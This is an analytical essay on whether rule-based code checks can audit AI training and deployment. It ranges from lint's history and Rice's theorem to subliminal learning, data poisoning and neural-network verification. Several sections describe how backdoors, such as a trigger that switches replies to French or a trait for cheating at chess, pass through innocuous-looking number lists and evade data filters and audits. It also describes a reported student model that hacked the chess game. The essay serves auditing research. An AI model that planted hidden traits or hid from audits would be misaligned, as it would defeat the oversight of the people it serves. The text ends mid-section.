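# Linting as a Governance Tool: Do Rule-Based Code Checks Transfer to Auditing AI Training and Deployment?

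## Linters, AI pipelines and audits: the background

A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and prints a warning wherever the code matches a pattern on a fixed list. Programmers use linters to catch mistakes early, such as an unused variable or a comparison that can never be true. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to apply a similar method to AI systems by turning legal and safety requirements into rules that a program checks before a model goes into use. It is unclear whether the method carries over, because a linter inspects instructions that somebody wrote, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from numbers set during training.

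### Johnson's lint

Stephen Johnson wrote the original lint at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s for the programming language C. In *What sparked lint?*, a post to a mailing list on Unix history, Johnson (2017) traced it to a common accident. A C file at that time did not state what arguments the functions in other files took, so a programmer could change a function, miss some of the calls to it, and usually find out through a crash. Johnson had a half-built compiler that could already parse C, and he made it print one line for every function call and definition, with the name, location and argument types. He sorted the lines, and a small second program reported every function whose calls and definition did not match. He named it after the lint trap in his clothes dryer. Johnson noted that Barbara Ryder, also at Bell Labs, had earlier written PFORT, which flagged FORTRAN code that would not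 work across the six major compilers of the day.

By 1978 the list of checks had grown. Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, described warnings for unused variables and functions, variables used before they are assigned a value, unreachable statements, functions that return a value on some paths but not others, and code that works on one make of computer but fails on another.

He kept all this out of the compiler partly because the compiler had to be fast, and not comparing types across separately compiled files saved time. Lint could run more slowly and check the whole program. The other reason was that C had grown out of languages without types, and much working code relied on the old habits. Ritchie (1993), who designed C, recalled in *The Development of the C Language* that compilers in 1977 still accepted an assignment between an integer and a pointer (a memory address). A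 separate checker could apply stricter rules without breaking existing code, because programmers could ignore its warnings and still compile their programs.

One of Johnson's own examples shows what legal but suspicious code looks like:

```c
if( x&077 == 0 ) ...
```

A programmer who writes `x&077 == 0` presumably wants to know whether the lowest six bits of `x` are all zero. In binary, `077` is six ones, and `&` keeps only the bits that two numbers share, so `x&077` picks out the lowest six bits of `x`. But C applies `==` before `&`. It first compares `077` with 0, which is false and so gives 0, and then combines `x` with that 0, which always gives 0. The condition is therefore never true, and the code that depends on it never runs. The expression is valid C, so a compiler would accept it, but lint printed a warning that encouraged parentheses, as in `(x&077) == 0`. C inherited this order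 from its predecessor, B, where `&` also served as the logical "and". When C got a separate operator for that, Ritchie and his colleagues left the precedence of `&` unchanged to make old programs easier to convert.

Some of the facts Johnson's program needed are impossible to discover from source code, so he used approximations. For example, lint assumes that a function can be called if its name appears anywhere. He also wrote that messages saying something might be a bug are easy to generate, but lose their credibility if too few of them uncover real bugs. Partly for this reason, lint by default did not report unreachable statements in code generated by other programs, such as the parser generator yacc. There could be hundreds of these statements, and the user could do nothing about them, though an option turned the reports back on. Lint also accepted explicit type conversions by default,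 because Johnson took them as a sign of the programmer's intent. Later linters generalize this with suppressions, which are comments or settings that tell the tool to skip a warning.

### The family that followed

Compilers have since adopted many of lint's checks, and programmers now use "linter" for similar tools in most languages. Linters are one type of tool that examines programs without running them.

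| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Rewrites the layout of code and leaves its meaning alone | gofmt puts any Go program into one standard layout |
| Linter | Matches code against a list of suspect patterns | Ruff flags a Python import that nothing uses |
| Type checker | Works out what kind of value each expression holds and reports mismatches | ty reports a call that passes text to a function that takes a number |
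| Deep bug finder | Follows values along many possible paths through a program | CodeQL traces text from a web form into a database command |
| Proof tool | Tries to prove mathematically that code meets a written specification | Frama-C can prove that a C function never reads past the end of an array |

The tools lower in the table find subtler faults but need more input. A formatter needs only the text of the code, while a proof tool needs someone to write down, in logic, what the code should do. Some linters are designed for machine-learning code. *scicode-lint* (2026) lists several, including MLScent, which has 76 detectors, and mllint, which checks project practices such as whether a team uses version control.

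AI companies have a direct interest in these tools because their own models now write so much code. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Astral, which makes Ruff and ty, to bring Astral's tools closer to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A month earlier, Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) had described an internal OpenAI product for which Codex wrote every line of code. A commentary on that post, *Harness Engineering*, reports that the product has over a million lines and that custom linters help keep the agents to the planned architecture. By Lopopolo's account, Codex also wrote the tests and internal tooling, so it produced both the code and the checks on it.

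### Errors, gates and audits

Everything in the table is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A dynamic test runs the program and observes what it does. A test would expose the fault in the line of C above only if somebody ran the program with a suitable value, such as 64, and noticed that the expected action did not happen. Lint could find the fault from the text, for all values at once. However, a test yields facts about a real run, while static analysis often relies on guesses about the data.

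A static check can produce a false positive, which is a warning where there is no fault, or a false negative, which is a failure to report a fault. Johnson's lint could not recognise that some functions, such as `exit`, never return to the code that called them, and this caused both kinds of error. Lint did not report statements placed after a call to `exit`, although they can never run. If a function returned a value on one path and called `exit` on the other, lint warned that it might finish without a value, although such a function is sound.

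A checker's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it reports. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), researchers had language models write machine-learning programs under instructions that ruled out certain constructions, but nothing enforced the instructions. They then ran static detectors over all 1,020 final programs. The detectors flagged 24, and manual review confirmed 22 as violations, four of which refitted their data preparation at prediction time. Precision was therefore about 92 per cent. Recall is unknown because the manual review covered only the flagged programs, and the researchers say that their audit does not prove the others are free of violations. If the other 996 programs contained 22 more violations, recall would be 50 per cent and precision would still be about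 92 per cent.

Developers can ignore a warning, so teams enforce it with a gate, a point in the pipeline that work cannot pass until a check succeeds. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations turn principles for responsible AI into engineering practice. In a recurring design, staff translate a requirement into a machine-readable rule, a program called a policy engine evaluates the rule, and the pipeline blocks any model that misses a safety threshold or whose origin nobody can verify. Johnson's lint only advised the person who ran it, whereas a gate can block their work, so its errors do more harm. A false positive stops good work, and a false negative lets a fault through with a record that it passed.

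An audit is broader than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a qualified party methodically examining an organisation's records, technology and statements about itself, in order to assure others that the statements are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms one specific claim (such as how much computing power a training run used), from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The audits it proposes for the most capable AI developers include both, with independent auditors and deep access to non-public information. By these definitions, a lint run is a small act of verification that checks whether a file contains a pattern. Somebody still has to judge whether the pattern matters and whether the file is the one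 the company used. The paper lists the risk of auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the problems to solve first.

### What a person can read in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is the chain of code, settings, data and people that trains a model and puts it into use. Few developers show the whole chain, but Apertus does. It is a family of language models from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, released together with their training data, code, settings and major intermediate versions. It also reports the project's mistakes fairly openly, which makes the project useful for seeing which mistakes a reader could have caught.

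The chain begins with data. The smaller model continued its training on about 4 trillion tokens (fragments of text or the equivalent pieces of images and sound), which is too much for anyone to read in full. A person can read the list of datasets with their versions and licences, each source's share of the mixture, the scripts that filter the material, and a sample of the material itself. Such records matter because data can go missing without causing an error. The team had to discard its first training run for the smaller model, in part because the mixture lacked its good English web text, its mathematics and its code. The files were spread across personal directories, no single manifest listed them, and the launch scripts picked up only some of them. The run started normally, and the gap showed only later, as weak performance on text. Another time, a faulty script removed an entire dataset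 because of one suspect sample, but the team noticed before training began.

Training code is ordinary software, so a linter can read it. Its settings fit on a page or two and include how many examples the model sees at once, how long each may be, and how far each step may move the model's parameters (the learning rate). A reader can see a value without being able to tell whether it is a good one. The discarded Apertus run also had a peak learning rate twice that of the previous generation. Small experiments had favoured that rate, but it did not suit the full-scale run. Inconsistencies between settings are easier to spot. The team left the last training stage out of the released 70-billion-parameter model because it appeared to damage the model's mathematics, and found after the release that two stages had used different settings for the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.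 A lint rule can easily compare two configuration files, provided somebody has thought to write it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Apertus, much of the reward function is plain code. One program compares mathematical answers with known solutions, another runs the model's code against test cases and gives a reward only if all of them pass, and others check whether an answer respects stated constraints. A person can read all of this code, including the test cases. In a later stage, a second language model judges which answers are more helpful. A person can read the instructions given to the judge, but its verdicts come from another trained model.

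This process produces the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does. A person can open the file, read the names and sizes of the tables inside, and compare digital fingerprints to check whether two copies are identical. But reading the billions of numbers directly tells a person almost nothing about how the model will respond to a question.

Evaluation is therefore a dynamic test, since it requires running the model, but the test questions, scoring code, logs and results can all be read. An error in the evaluation can be mistaken for an error in the model. When Xu and colleagues converted their checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for evaluation, the conversion dropped a setting that controls how the model tracks positions in a text, and gave no warning. The converted copies scored worse than the originals, so the missing setting accounted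 for part of what at first looked like a decline in the model.

Packaging bundles the weights with the tokenizer, the configuration, a licence, documentation and a template that formats conversations for the model. Apart from the weights, these are mostly short texts, and some safety properties can be read directly from them. For example, the template for Apertus's training conversations always fills the slot for system instructions, using an empty block if there are none, so that user input cannot end up there.

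To deploy a model, an operator writes standing instructions, declares the tools the model may call, and sets permissions for what those tools may access. Apertus receives its tools as short type declarations, such as one for a function that takes a city's name and returns the weather. A person can read the declarations, the permissions, and the code that handles the model's output. After launch, they can also read the logs of what the model did.

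The checks described so far assume a reader with good access, and outsiders usually see much less. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining, the long first phase of training. The 14 releases that qualified as open source met 16.07 criteria on average. The 27 that published their weights but little else met 5.19 on average, and none of them gave access to its training code. The gap is partly due to how the groups were defined, since access to code and data helped decide which group a release belonged to. Even so, for most published models an outside linter would have little to check apart from the weights and the packaging. Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve from one release to the next. Between successive releases in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted 38 cases where the later release no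 longer met a criterion and 28 where it newly met one.

### The case for transfer in six premises

No single author argues the full case that linting carries over to AI pipelines, so the six premises below are a reconstruction. They state what would have to be true for a clean lint report on a pipeline to mean what advocates of linting want it to mean.

1. An artefact, meaning any item that the pipeline contains or produces (code, settings, data, weights, a log, a document), shows a reader what matters about the system.
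2. Somebody can put what matters as a rule, and a program can find violations of that rule reliably.
3. People act on the warnings.
4. Work that meets the rule still meets the rule's purpose, even when someone is under pressure to pass.
5. The same input gets the same verdict every time.
6. A pass supports a claim that an outsider can rely on.

How many of these a check needs depends on how it is used. A developer who wants help finding mistakes needs only the first three, and even those can be imperfect. Lint was used this way in 1978. The person who ran it was normally the person who wanted the bug found, so there was nobody to deceive and no third party to convince. Its results were also repeatable, since the program read the same file the same way each time. Once a manager requires code to pass the check, developers have a reason to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose,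 and they may dispute or exploit inconsistent results. If a regulator or customer has to trust the result without seeing the files, the check needs everything on the list.

Some researchers support parts of the case for checking AI systems with rules. Among the proposals that Nirujan and colleagues review, Nweke and Yeng link each regulatory obligation to a technical control, each control to an executable check, and each check to a record of evidence. Their gate can block a model when the evidence is missing or unverifiable. Butt and colleagues apply such rules at several points from data preparation to operation, and a model advances only if the evidence satisfies all that apply. These designs depend on nearly every premise of the case at once, and the same review gives reasons for caution. Words like "fairness" and "transparency" do not specify what to measure or what threshold to apply,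 so two teams can encode the same principle as different rules. Nirujan and colleagues call this difficulty the policy-to-code gap. Many of the studies offer an architecture or a prototype, and fewer test one over time in real production. Checks also depend on records that are sometimes missing. Foalem and colleagues, whose work the review summarises, looked at 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers log training metrics and system performance but rarely fairness measures or privacy parameters.

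For a single requirement, one premise can hold while another fails. Suppose a rule requires a human to confirm every consequential decision a model makes. For *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026), researchers looked for such confirmation in open-source projects. They searched Python files for imports that reveal the use of a model, then traced the control flow from the model's output to see whether it drives the system's behaviour directly or waits for a person. This partly supports the first premise, since a confirmation step, or its absence, leaves a trace in code. The second premise is weaker, because outputs pass through confidence thresholds, voting schemes and domain rules before a decision is made, and the researchers classified the decisions by hand, with a second author checking the work. Even if someone automated this classification successfully and developers fixed what it flagged,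 a company in a hurry could add a confirmation button that its staff press without reading. The code would pass on every run, but an outsider who relied on the result would know only that the button exists, not whether anyone had used it to stop a bad decision.

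## What can be decided by reading code, data or weights

The case for transfer first assumes that a reader can learn what matters about a system from some artefact in the pipeline. In ordinary software, the source code and the input together determine what the program does, but a theorem from the 1950s shows that no tool can work out every program's behaviour from its text. Trained models add a separate difficulty because their code does not determine most of their behaviour.

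### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. It concerns what a program computes, regardless of how the program is written. Suppose every program has a number, and let φₑ be the function that program number e computes. This function may be partial, meaning that the program runs forever on some inputs and returns nothing. Let C be any set of such functions, for example those that return 0 for at least one input. According to Rice's theorem, an algorithm can decide for every e whether φₑ is in C if and only if C is empty or contains all partial computable functions. In those two cases, the algorithm can answer no every time or yes every time, respectively. For any other C, every algorithm fails on some program, either by answering wrongly or by never answering.

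The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program `p` ever stops on a given input `x`. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. If one existed, somebody could write a program that takes another program's text and uses the algorithm to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. The new program would then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

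Now suppose that an algorithm D could decide membership of some C that is neither empty nor all-inclusive. Consider the function of a program that never returns anything, and assume that it lies outside C. (If it lies inside, swap D's answers and run the same argument on the functions outside C.) Since C is not empty, some program `q` computes a function in it. For any `p` and `x`, one can then write this program:

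```python
def r(y):
    p(x)          # may run for ever
    return q(y)
```

If `p` stops on `x`, then `r` computes the same function as `q`, so its function is in C. If `p` never stops on `x`, then `r` never returns anything, and its function is outside C. D's output for `r` would therefore show whether `p` stops on `x`, but Turing proved that no program can determine this in general.

Linters remain useful because many of their rules concern the form of a program. For example, a simple search can determine whether a file contains a call to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check, because two programs can compute the same function even if only one contains the call. Other rules concern behaviour, which linters approximate with some errors. Johnson's lint treated a function as callable if its name appeared anywhere, replacing an undecidable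 question with an easy one that usually has the same answer. The theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about most of the programs people write, or one that sometimes returns "don't know".

### Soundness and completeness

An analysis is sound if it misses no violation of the property it checks. It is complete if it never reports a violation where there is none. Either is easy to get alone: a tool that warns about every division in a program is sound for division by zero, and a tool that never warns about anything is complete. This program shows how two more sensible tools can go wrong:

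```python
def f(n):               # n is any whole number
    a = n * n + 1
    b = n - 7
    x = 1 / a           # always safe
    return x + 1 / b    # fails when n is 7
```

Suppose the first tool tracks the range of values each variable might take and warns whenever a divisor's range includes zero. It has no information about `n`, so it treats `n * n` as the product of two unknown numbers, which could be −1, and warns that `a` might be zero. This is a false alarm, because a square is never negative. Its warning about `b` is correct, and it will never miss a division by zero, because its ranges always include every value a variable can take. To avoid false alarms, the second tool warns only if a divisor is certain to be zero. It reports nothing here and misses the fault in the last line.

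Anyone relying on a clean report needs to know whether the tool that produced it can miss violations. If it can't, the report amounts to a proof that there are none. Most linters can miss violations, so a clean report from one means only that it found nothing. They also raise some false alarms. For behavioural properties of programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is sound (misses no violations), complete (raises no false alarms) and certain to finish.

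### One training script, two models

A company could train two assistants from the same base model, using the same script, library versions, settings and random seed. Both runs read a file called `train.jsonl`, but its contents differ. In the first run, every reply in the file is in English, while in the second, the reply is in French whenever the user's message contains a woman's name. Only the second model will then tend to answer in French when a message is signed "Maria". A lint rule that checks the code has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict. If the rule is meant to establish whether the model always answers in English, that verdict is wrong for one of the two models.

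This argument needs no computability theory, and in one respect it goes further than Rice's. Rice's theorem allows for a tool that is right about nearly all real programs. Here, neither a better tool nor a human expert with unlimited time could find the answer by reading the code, because the code doesn't contain it. If conventional software behaves differently in special circumstances, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, the condition must be somewhere in the program. A model can learn such a condition without it appearing in any line of code.

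Rules on code can still decide much about how a training run proceeds. They can check that the script verifies a dataset's digital fingerprint before loading it, or that it keeps test data out of training. They can also decide some things about the finished system if ordinary code processes the model's output before it reaches users. For example, if that code passes on only the words "approve" and "refer", anyone who reads it can be certain that no customer will receive a French sentence, whatever the weights contain.

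Settings are easy to read, but it is hard to tell from their values how they will affect the model, as the learning rate of the discarded Apertus run showed. A rule can confirm that the random seed is 42, but it can't determine from that number how the model will differ from one trained with seed 43.

### Linting the data

Linting the data as well would work in the example, because a program can detect French text. Rules can also usefully find forbidden words, duplicates, missing fields and unsuitable licences. But the first premise holds only if whatever changes a model's behaviour leaves a pattern in the data that a rule can match. Research on subliminal learning gives strong evidence against this. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait by training on the output of a "teacher" model, even though the output has no meaningful connection to the trait.

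Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 for traits that included a fondness for particular animals and general misbehaviour. The OpenAI models in their main experiments are no longer available for fine-tuning, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download. The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a standing instruction that it loves an animal, such as pandas. The researchers show it a few numbers and ask for up to ten more between 0 and 999. From 30,000 replies, they keep only correctly formatted lists of numbers and train the student on 10,000 of them. The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student trains on lists from a model that never had the instruction. The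 researchers then ask both students about their favourite animal.

The student picked up the teacher's preference for several of the animals, and the effects were larger when the experiment was extended to politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the control student named Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78 per cent. Results varied widely. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students trained on lists from a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did.

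A reader would have found little to distinguish the trait lists from the control lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell them apart, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both sets favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, about equally.

### The condition on shared base models

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. It is easiest to follow for a single small step of training. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output of the model responds to each weight at w. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared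 difference between them, its first step changes the student's weights by about s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of d and s measures whether the two changes point the same way:

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly towards it whenever the outputs differ. The input enters only through J. The result therefore holds for lists of numbers just as it does for essays about pandas. If the student started from other weights, its matrix would differ from the teacher's, the product would no longer be a square, and the guarantee would disappear. (The derivation covers teachers that acquired their trait by training; a teacher with an instruction has unchanged weights and falls outside it.)

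The first experiments fitted this account. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in one case from the original work, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that both models must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a shift in the output, and that networks with different starting points may never develop matching structures.

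A lint rule could easily check such a condition by comparing the base model named in a dataset's records with the student's base model and flagging a match, but the condition turns out to be looser than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their initial weights or the order of their training data. For each kind of pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control was.

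| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, although the largest gain between Pythia models that shared only their design and training corpus was 61.1 points. In Pythia, the strongest cross-model results often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the danger in practice. A rule about shared base models would catch the main route but miss the smaller ones, and it would depend on honest records of where the data came from.

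### What the number lists can carry

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the same channel can carry something more elaborate than a taste for pandas, which is harmless and can be produced by a one-line instruction. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name, then had it generate 90,000 number sequences containing no names or French. A student trained on these sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names that the teacher had trained on, on 20.2 per cent of those with new female names, and never on prompts with male names or no names. The student is a weaker version of the second assistant in the thought experiment, and a search for French in its training data would find nothing.

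However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which hold more information than the chosen numbers alone. A version with plain number lists also transferred the rule, but it used 4.5 million of them. In another experiment, the model played a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The researchers steered a teacher towards cheating, then trained a student on numbers it produced. The student tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model before this training.

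Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when training changed all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a model with 160 million parameters when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student, fine-tuned under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that same prompt. With no system prompt the figure was 13.0 per cent, and under Qwen's default prompt it was 0.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the model before training. This fragility makes accidental transfer less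 likely, but it also means a tester who uses a different system prompt could miss the trait completely.

### Can a filter remove a trait?

Banning the tokens that carry a trait may not suppress it, because the model can start over-producing others. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested such bans on teacher models that had a trait and were writing lists of numbers, punctuation, code and other material without words. They found the character that a teacher over-produced most compared with a neutral one, banned it, had the teacher write new lists, and repeated the process. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, banning one over-produced character brought out another. This never happened in 24 comparison runs with neutral teachers.

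When the researchers broadened the ban to all digits, a teacher instructed to love snails began to write the word "snail", which made up 1.9 per cent of its list items. When they banned the name, the teacher wrote fragments such as "snai", which made up 2.6 per cent. After they banned the first three letters, items such as "snill" and "snoo" made up 2.4 per cent. The bans were less effective against traits that came from an instruction than against those that came from fine-tuning, where banning the first fragment of the animal's name closed the route.

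The filter with the widest ban in the study cut the transfer from teacher to student to a quarter of its former strength. But the lists of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher were still 81 per cent as different in their character frequencies as before, so the visible difference was a poor guide to what a student would learn. Shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in several instruction-tuned models but is less promising for Pythia. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removes all order, the random numbers kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

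The frequencies may help an auditor, because comparing whole datasets can reveal patterns that are not visible in single lists. Kim and Choi detected that one teacher with a preference for slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. They had two halves of 12,288 answers per teacher, matching lists from a neutral teacher, and a threshold to exclude chance differences. Without the threshold, even two neutral prompts differed in 8 to 40 features. An auditor who receives a finished dataset normally has no neutral version to compare it with, and no reason to connect a surplus of 8s with slugs.

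A search for one suspected trait can also miss the one that the student acquires. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Besides numbers, their training data included solutions to mathematics problems and Python code, which are closer to what companies use when they train one model on another's output.

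### Harmless items, harmful total

In the experiments so far, the suspect data came from a teacher model with the trait, so records of the data's origin would at least have given a warning. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, report preliminary experiments without a teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers with an ordinary program and estimated how much training on each one would push a model towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. When they left selected numbers out of the training signal, the model's stated favourite changed. Each remaining number was as random as any other, so there was no bad item for a rule to find. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with different seeds, so a list of dangerous numbers for one model would be of little use for another.

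The effect of an example also depends on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each under an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, a rate similar to that before fine-tuning. The researchers then added four clean examples, under a normal assistant instruction, for every cheating one. Misaligned answers rose to 16 per cent under the cheating instruction but did not change under a normal one. Their explanation is that when the dataset contains only cheating examples, the task and the unusual instruction always appear together, and training ties the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, so training ties the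 behaviour to the instruction instead. A team that tested the cheating examples by training on them alone would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) divides the possible sources of misalignment by whether they would be visible in the data used for post-training, the phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It counts two kinds as detectable. In direct misalignment, the data rewards a bad behaviour that the model later repeats, such as writing the expected test results into a program. In emergent misalignment, the data rewards a narrow and perhaps minor fault, and the model generalises from it to different and possibly worse behaviour.

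Anthropic lists three kinds of misalignment as undetectable in this data. Pretraining misalignment arises during pretraining, and post-training fails to remove it. In deceptive alignment, the model reasons in ways that nobody can detect and deliberately produces harmless-looking data. In proxy misalignment, every item may look harmless, but the model still learns the wrong lesson from the collection as a whole. For example, each refusal in a dataset may be reasonable, but if refusals and helpful answers are badly balanced, the model may learn to refuse too much. Anthropic considers the pretraining and proxy kinds less severe at current capability levels, because it sees no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be coherent, strategic or covert.

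The boundary between the groups is not completely firm. Anthropic gives a backdoor inserted by data poisoning as an example of the direct, detectable kind, but six months later the French backdoor of Dubiński and colleagues passed through number lists. Checks can also miss faults that are detectable in principle. Anthropic's check of its training environments found many faults before training but missed some others. Conversely, a rule can sometimes check an aggregate. Counting refusals in a dataset is easy, provided somebody knows that this total matters and what value would be safe. For the random numbers of Long and Paulo, the only known way to find the relevant total is to train a model first.

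### Proofs about the weights

If the data is an unreliable guide, an auditor could turn to the weights, which together with the code that runs them determine every output. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because a fixed network puts each input through the same finite series of calculations and always stops. A program could in principle test every possible input, but there are too many to test in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 256 levels for each there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

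Formal verification tries to prove that a neural network's output meets a user-specified condition for every input in a user-specified region, without testing the inputs one by one. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the user wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The limit is loose because the tool treats the two terms as independent when both depend on x, the same error that caused the false alarm about `n * n`. Splitting the region at zero proves the claim. If x is at least 0, the second term is zero and the output is at most 1; if x is at most 0, the first term is zero and the output is again at most 1. In larger networks the number of cases can double with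 every ReLU.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a good picture of what the best tools can do. The networks in the competition range from about 100 to 138 million parameters, and the properties are all precise statements about numbers. Some examples:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
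|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The system is stable within a given region |
| Classifier of sentences | about 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a given box gets the same label |
| Image classifiers built as transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Components of databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Errors stay within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output |
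| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The problems are not a sample of the networks in everyday use. The people who proposed the transformers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and other teams simplified their networks to suit the competition. Apertus's smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, is about 58 times the size of the largest network in the competition and roughly 100,000 times the size of those transformer classifiers. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Some large networks in the competition have only two or five, which leaves far less to cover than a page of text.

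Networks also lose accuracy when they are trained to be provable. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs possible. On a standard set of small images, one of them labels only 57 per cent of the images correctly, and the verification tool can prove that a correct label survives any change of up to 8/255 for only 35 per cent of the images.

The tools also have faults. Eight of the 13 returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second and returned no incorrect results. Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox samples many inputs and searches for extreme outputs, so when it reports that a property holds, it may have missed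 a violation between its samples. SuperSimple is incomplete, meaning that it returns "unknown" if its ranges are too loose. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can affect whether a counterexample counts near the edge of a property.

For a language model, the greater problem is stating what to prove. The sentence classifier in the table comes closest to solving it. Its makers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, converted each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A tool can prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly, but not that the next paraphrase will fall inside the box. The proof also leaves out the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers. Nobody has a comparable box for "requests that a dishonest person might make", or a numerical condition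 that all honest answers satisfy.

An auditor could look for unusual structure in the weights without proving anything about them. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient examination will find. Less carefully hidden traits may be easier to locate. Nief and colleagues used a standard matrix calculation to separate each of the additions LoRA had made to a student model's weights into directions. In all but the largest additions, the first direction alone reproduced most of the subliminal effect. The calculation needs only the weights, but to find out that the direction concerned cats or eagles, the researchers still had to run the model and ask for its favourite animal.

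## Rules for training code and datasets

Training code is the best place to test the second premise, that a program can reliably find violations of a written rule, because some mistakes in training code follow a recognisable pattern. Data leakage is a good example to examine in detail because it has a precise definition, it can make a worthless model look accurate, and several tools search for it.

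### How a model can appear to predict random labels

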